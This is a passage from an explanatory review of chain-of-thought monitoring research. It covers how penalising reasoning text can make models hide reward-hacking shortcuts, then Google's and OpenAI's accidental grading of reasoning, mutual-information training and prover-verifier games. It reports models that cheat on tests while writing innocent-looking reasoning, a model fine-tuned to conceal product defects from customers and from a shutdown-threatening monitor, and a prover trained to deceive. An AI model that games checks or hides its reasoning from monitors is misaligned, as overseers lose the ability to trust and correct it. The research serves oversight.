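Transfer utility is more closely related to the length of the text, with a correlation of 0.68, than to the model's accuracy, for which Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39. Long texts that spell out each step gave the small models more information to use, although people find long texts tiring. Roytburg and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility, but Kimi-K2 and R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility in the table is only about −0.17.

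A text that begins "the answer is 5" would score very well on transfer utility while explaining nothing, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of each text before the correct answer first appeared. The rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, and also changed little when a different small model read the text.

The researchers had small models judge whether each text was correct, to test whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak monitor can detect mistakes. On maths, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms, both for mistakes the researchers had inserted and for the models' own. On the law-school questions, it predicted fewer false alarms but not more detected errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after they adjusted for length. A small model can recheck arithmetic but not a chemistry fact it never learned.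 All the readers in this study were models, so the ranking may differ for people.

### What a summary adds and removes

A summary can make reasoning easier to read by expanding abbreviations, completing sentences and putting steps in order. It can also remove dead ends and repetition. But these changes may make the reasoning seem more orderly and confident than it was.

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking, and that the model doing the thinking never receives the summaries. Editing a summary therefore can't show what caused the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial summaries with fuller versions of the reasoning and found that the summaries leave out detail, but that alone doesn't show whether the missing detail was important.

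What a summary should keep depends on what its reader needs. Some systems periodically replace a model's reasoning with a summary and have the model continue from there. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a summariser for this purpose by rewarding summaries from which the model continues much as it would have from the full text. The summariser therefore learns to keep what the model still needs.

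*InftyThink+* (2026) tested a similar system by replacing the model's summaries with another model's. Before reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. The effects are small, but they suggest that the model had learned to write summaries suited to its own later reasoning.

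These tests show whether a summary preserves what a model needs to finish a problem. A person checking for misconduct may need details that the model can do without, such as a passing mention of a hint. Researchers could test whether a summary keeps such details by giving one group the full text and another the summary, then comparing their answers to specific questions, such as whether the original reasoning mentioned the hint and which value it described as uncertain.

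### Asking the model what it meant

A model asked to explain an unclear passage it wrote may interpret the passage much as an outsider would. Levy and colleagues stress that only the tokens persist from one step to the next. The network can recompute its earlier activations from the tokens, but experiments on introspection suggest that models can report little of what these activations contain. If the software has removed the reasoning text from the conversation, the model can't reread it.

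A convincing reply is not much better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an unconvincing one. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants most often found the one-sided arguments for R1's answers helpful for understanding how "the AI" had reached them, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments afterwards.

A model's explanation of its own wording can still suggest something to test. If a model writes that it uses "land" to mean "merge", a researcher can swap the words in its reasoning and check whether the model continues in the same way.

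### Reading one short trace

Suppose that someone asks a model about a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The connecting train leaves at 12:20, and changing takes 10 minutes. Can the passenger catch it? The model writes this invented reasoning text, then answers no:

"Arr 12:15. Conn 12:20, gap 5, need 10. Hmm, wait. Checker prob wants no. Gap fails anyway."

The table separates what a reader can conclude from the words alone from what they may be tempted to add:

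| Words | Supported by the text | Tempting addition | Test of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr 12:15" | The text gives the correct arrival time. | The model added the hours and minutes the way people do. | Trace the calculation in the activations. |
| "gap 5, need 10" | The text contains a comparison that settles the question. | The model used this comparison to reach its answer. | Change 12:15 to 12:05, delete everything after it and let the model continue. The answer should become yes. |
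| "Hmm, wait" | The model wrote a common phrase of hesitation. | The model was unsure. | Compare a confidence probe at this point with its readings where the model didn't hesitate. |
| "Checker" | The text mentions a checker. | The model believed that an automatic grader would mark its answer. | Collect many of the model's uses of the word and see what it refers to. |
| "prob wants no" | The text attributes a preference to the checker. | The model answered no to please the checker. | Move the connection to 12:30, so that the right answer is yes, and see whether the model still says no when it writes this sentence. |
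| "Gap fails anyway" | The text gives a reason for no that doesn't involve the checker. | The model would have said no without thinking about the checker. | Resample from before "Checker", keep only the runs where the idea doesn't return, and count the answers. |

In the 12:30 test, the model may never write the sentence about the checker without prompting. A researcher could insert it, but models often ignore inserted text, so a "yes" answer would be weak evidence that the checker's preference had no influence. A "no" answer would be more informative, provided the model reliably answers "yes" without the sentence.

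None of these tests can show that the text is complete. If the user had also said in the prompt that the connection looked too tight, that remark might have influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning. To detect this, the researcher would have to suspect it and run the model again without the remark.

A monitor looking for models that think about how someone will check their answers could flag this text without knowing whether the thought affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* recommends that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning state what property the claim is about, what kind of text they examined and what evidence they have. The kind of text matters here because a summary might describe the arithmetic accurately but leave out the checker, as in "I worked out the arrival time and found that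 the passenger has too little time to change."

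## What happens when the reasoning text itself is trained

A developer who finds "Checker prob wants no" in a model's reasoning might penalise such sentences in training. The penalty could make them disappear by stopping the model from choosing answers to suit the checker, or by stopping it only from writing about doing so.

Suppose that a model writes programs and earns one point for each program that passes the visible tests. An honest program passes half the time. A shortcut that works only for those tests always passes. In 100 attempts the model takes the shortcut 40 times, and its reasoning text mentions it every time. The developer now deducts 0.8 points for each mention. Training could end in either of two ways (all figures are invented):

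| | Before | Shortcuts gone | Only the mentions gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Reasoning texts that mention one | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Points deducted | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points after deductions | 38 | 50 | 70 |

The penalty is zero whether the model stops taking shortcuts or just stops mentioning them, and the total reward is higher for the silent shortcut. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it never applies to a silent shortcut. However, training can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, so a model that always mentions its shortcuts may stop taking them before it ever takes one silently. To find out which happened, the developer needs a measure of shortcuts that doesn't depend on the reasoning text, such as extra tests that don't affect the reward.

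Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training directly against a monitor that reads the reasoning text can teach a model to keep its undesirable behaviour and make it less legible, according to the summary in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A small Qwen model was trained on hard maths problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The model earned reward for satisfying both the checker and a monitor that looked for signs of cheating in its reasoning. It learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and then exploit the checker's fault in its answer.

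### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google published figures from its own training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a penalty for shortcuts that Google had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning text. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It contains four percentages, which measure different things:

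- Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text. This is a change relative to the start of training.
- Features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common, again relative to the start.
- At the start, 11.2% of the shortcuts the model took were silent, meaning that the reasoning text did not mention them. This is a share of shortcuts, not of all attempts.
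- By the end, 36.4% of shortcuts were silent.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The ones the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The 61% drop therefore doesn't mean that the model openly took 61% fewer shortcuts. The model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

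In a comparable run after Google had stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention cheating less, though it is only one comparison. The quoted passage includes no such comparison for the 26% increase, which might have happened without the penalty, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The model also took some shortcuts without mentioning them from the beginning, so training could reinforce that behaviour.

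Weaker pressure may do no measurable damage. OpenAI discovered that the models grading attempts in some of its reinforcement learning could see the reasoning text. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the text had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the effect was probably small, but describes how these tests could miss serious damage.

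Suppose the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those. Since 1.5% of attempts are affected, that is 0.0015% of all attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) In a run of ten trillion tokens, the review's guess at the scale, that would still be 150 million tokens. The model might learn to leave out these remarks without any change in its monitorability score. The review estimates a chance of about 3% that something like this happened. If it did, monitors would probably still catch harmful actions, according to the review, but developers would have lost evidence about what the model was inclined to do.

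### Training that looks only at the answer

Hiding the reasoning text from the grader doesn't fully protect the text from training pressure. For example, a grader might read only the final answer and deduct a point if it mentions taking a shortcut. If the answer mentions the shortcut 50% of the time when the reasoning does and 5% of the time when it doesn't, attempts whose reasoning mentions the shortcut lose 0.5 points on average and the others lose 0.05. Training applies the penalty to every token in an attempt, so reasoning that mentions the shortcut becomes rarer even though the grader never sees it.

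A developer can block this route by applying the reward only to the answer's tokens. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes answers more guarded can also make the reasoning more guarded. Researchers call this effect *spillover*, and Greenblatt's explanation of why Claude puts less of its reasoning into words relies on it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* cites an experiment by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which supervising only a model's output led it to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks that were not in the training. Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning can become obscure when nothing in the training puts pressure on it. These experiments establish that the effect exists, but its size in commercial training is unknown. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that spillover, and fine-tuning on the output of earlier models, affect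 monitorability more than OpenAI's accident did.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

If ordinary training can make reasoning text less informative, other training might make it more informative. The obvious method is to reward the model when a monitor correctly predicts misbehaviour from its reasoning text. This requires correct labels for the misbehaviour, and it trains the model to satisfy one particular monitor. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) got only limited and inconsistent gains from this method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

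Anwar, Bakker and their colleagues use *conditional mutual information* instead. This is the amount by which reading the reasoning text Z reduces uncertainty about the output O, for someone who already knows the prompt X. The model makes n attempts at the same prompt x. An attempt with reasoning text z_i and output o_i earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ ln p(o_i | x, z_i) − ln( (1/n) × Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k) ) ],

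where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the output and p is the model's own probability. The first term is high if the output is likely after the text that actually came before it. The second is high if the output would have been just as likely after the texts from the other attempts.

Suppose a model makes four attempts, each with a one-token output, and one outputs "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning text and 0.1 after each of the other three texts, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If "yes" is equally likely after all four texts, the reward is zero. A polite tone that all four texts share doesn't increase the reward, and the calculation doesn't use a judge's preferences.

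A clear explanation can also receive almost no reward. If all attempts at the divisor problem use Euclid's method and reach 21, then 21 is nearly certain after any of the texts, and every reward is close to zero. This training method rewards text that distinguishes one output from another, which is useful to a monitor but isn't the same as explaining well.

A model could also raise its reward in unhelpful ways, such as copying the answer into its reasoning. When the researchers removed the copies they could detect, a monitor did almost as well on the remaining text.

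The model might also develop a private code, which would count as informative because the probabilities used to judge this come from the model itself. To discourage this, the researchers limit how far the outputs that follow a given text can move from the original model's. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence and cap it at ε. If "hmm" did not lead to cheating before training, making it do so uses up part of that limit. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of texts, so that training concentrates on the rest.

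The harder problem is that the text may be informative about the wrong thing. Let Y be the property a monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats. Anwar and colleagues show that the total splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Reasoning text can carry information about whether the model cheated and about everything else in the output. Only the information about cheating helps the monitor. The text could reveal the name of every variable in a program without revealing that the program cheats. Seeing the text can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)) over seeing the prompt alone, where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the text adds about cheating once the prompt is known. If the text adds 0.02 units of information, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, and a real monitor may gain less.

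### Repairing three damaged models

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests the method on three models whose reasoning text had become less informative for different reasons.

A length penalty made GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning harder to monitor. Another model rated the reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 0 to 4, considering how complete and legible it was. The average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 steps of training for brevity. Mutual-information training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition maths. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability.

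The second model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The researchers gave it two visible tests for each task and kept back others to identify programs that passed only the visible ones. In the table, "caught" is the share of cheating programs that the monitor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of other programs that it flagged:

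| | Cheated | Correct | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No limit on changes to the output | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer text only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less. If it had cheated as often as before and the monitor had caught 37.4% of cases, 54 programs in 100 would still have contained undetected cheating. The paper calls a change of behaviour *replacement* and a more honest account of the same behaviour *revelation*. The reward doesn't favour either one.

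The researchers also tested whether the new reasoning text was responsible by having one version of the model write programs from the other version's text. The original model could already turn the new texts into correct programs, and for a given text, it made little difference which version wrote the program. This is strong evidence that the written steps helped determine the result, at least for this model.

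The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that answered customers' questions. Following a recipe by Haskins and colleagues, the researchers had fine-tuned it on documents that taught it to conceal product defects, and then on documents about a monitor that would have it shut down if it reasoned about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obscure reasoning, but the model's reasoning still became harder to monitor. Before the repair, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards it denied a defect in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%. Undetected denials fell from about 34 to about 2 per 100 of these conversations. The repair did not lengthen the reasoning.

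Results are more mixed for models that nobody had deliberately damaged. A small model from the R1 family answered harmful requests while a monitor tried to predict from part of the reasoning whether the answer would be unsafe. After training, the monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe answers equal weight, rose by 11 percentage points on one benchmark and by 5 on each of two others. In truncation tests, the text showed no more influence on the answer than before. Instead, the model less often wrote plans to comply that it did not carry out.

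The paper also claims that the method makes reasoning influence the answer more in undamaged models, but the evidence is weak. On a set of ethical questions, the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly moved the answer rose from 15% to 18%. The 95% intervals, 8–22% and 11–26%, mostly overlap. The texts had also become nearly twice as long, which gave them more room to contain such a passage.

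The method has drawbacks besides longer text. In the programming experiment, the share of programs that neither cheated nor worked rose from 2.5% to about 25%. Without the limit on changes to the output, it rose to nearly 69%, so the monitor's detection rate was better but the model was much less useful. Training also has to score every output after every text from the same prompt. With 16 attempts, the number in Anwar and colleagues' earlier paper, this means 256 scores per prompt, and long tasks with many actions would require even more computation.

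### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An older method, from before the first reasoning models, rewards text for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school maths problems for a smaller model, the *verifier*. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then wrote new solutions that had to be convincing and either right, in its helpful role, or wrong, in its sneaky role.

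One reward that fits their conditions is 1 + v for a solution that suits the role, where v is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and 0 for any other solution. A wrong solution in the helpful role therefore gets no reward, however persuasive it is. The sneaky role is used to train the verifier, which becomes harder to fool as it is trained on increasingly subtle errors.

As training progressed, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training produces a model that is good at deceiving people. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but its solutions were hard for people to evaluate. The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers. They call this loss of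 accuracy a *legibility tax*.

Prover-verifier training has a different goal from the mutual-information method. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as the ability to verify a solution, regardless of how the prover reached it. A model could find an answer by one route and write up another that is easier to check, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59, and the verifier would have no basis for rejecting it. This is fine for someone who only needs a correct answer, but it could make the text more misleading for someone who wants to know what the model was doing. Prover-verifier training also needs problems with known answers, whereas the mutual-information reward needs no labels.

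### Leaving the text alone or training it

The argument for leaving reasoning text untrained is that the text is useful evidence partly because nobody has rewarded the model for how it looks. Monitors do better with the text than without it, so making it less informative could make monitoring much worse. Baker and colleagues' experiments and Google's run support this argument against one kind of training, in which a grader reads the text and marks it down for what it reveals. They don't show that every reward that affects the text makes it less informative.

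Developers may also be unable to leave the reasoning text unchanged, because length penalties, answer training and fine-tuning on earlier models' reasoning all change it even when no one grades its content. Training on examples of reasoning about safety rules may have made o3's text more repetitive. For this reason, Redwood Research thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. A developer who does only that can still end up with uninformative text, as happened on a small scale with a length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B.

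The evidence for training the text comes mostly from models of up to 120 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately damaged, and from monitors that the models had no incentive to evade once the repair began. *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that the gains may not survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The method also doesn't remove a model's ability to hide things. The paper notes that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. GPT-OSS-120B showed no meaningful increase in control over its reasoning text after training, but the researchers tested this on science questions, where the model had little to hide.

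The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because developers can hide the reasoning from graders during the main training and apply the mutual-information method afterward. Relying only on the reasoning a model writes after this second stage would be risky, since the method can change what the model does as well as what it writes. A developer who keeps a copy of the model from before that stage can compare the two versions and search the earlier one's reasoning for rare remarks that the later one might no longer make.
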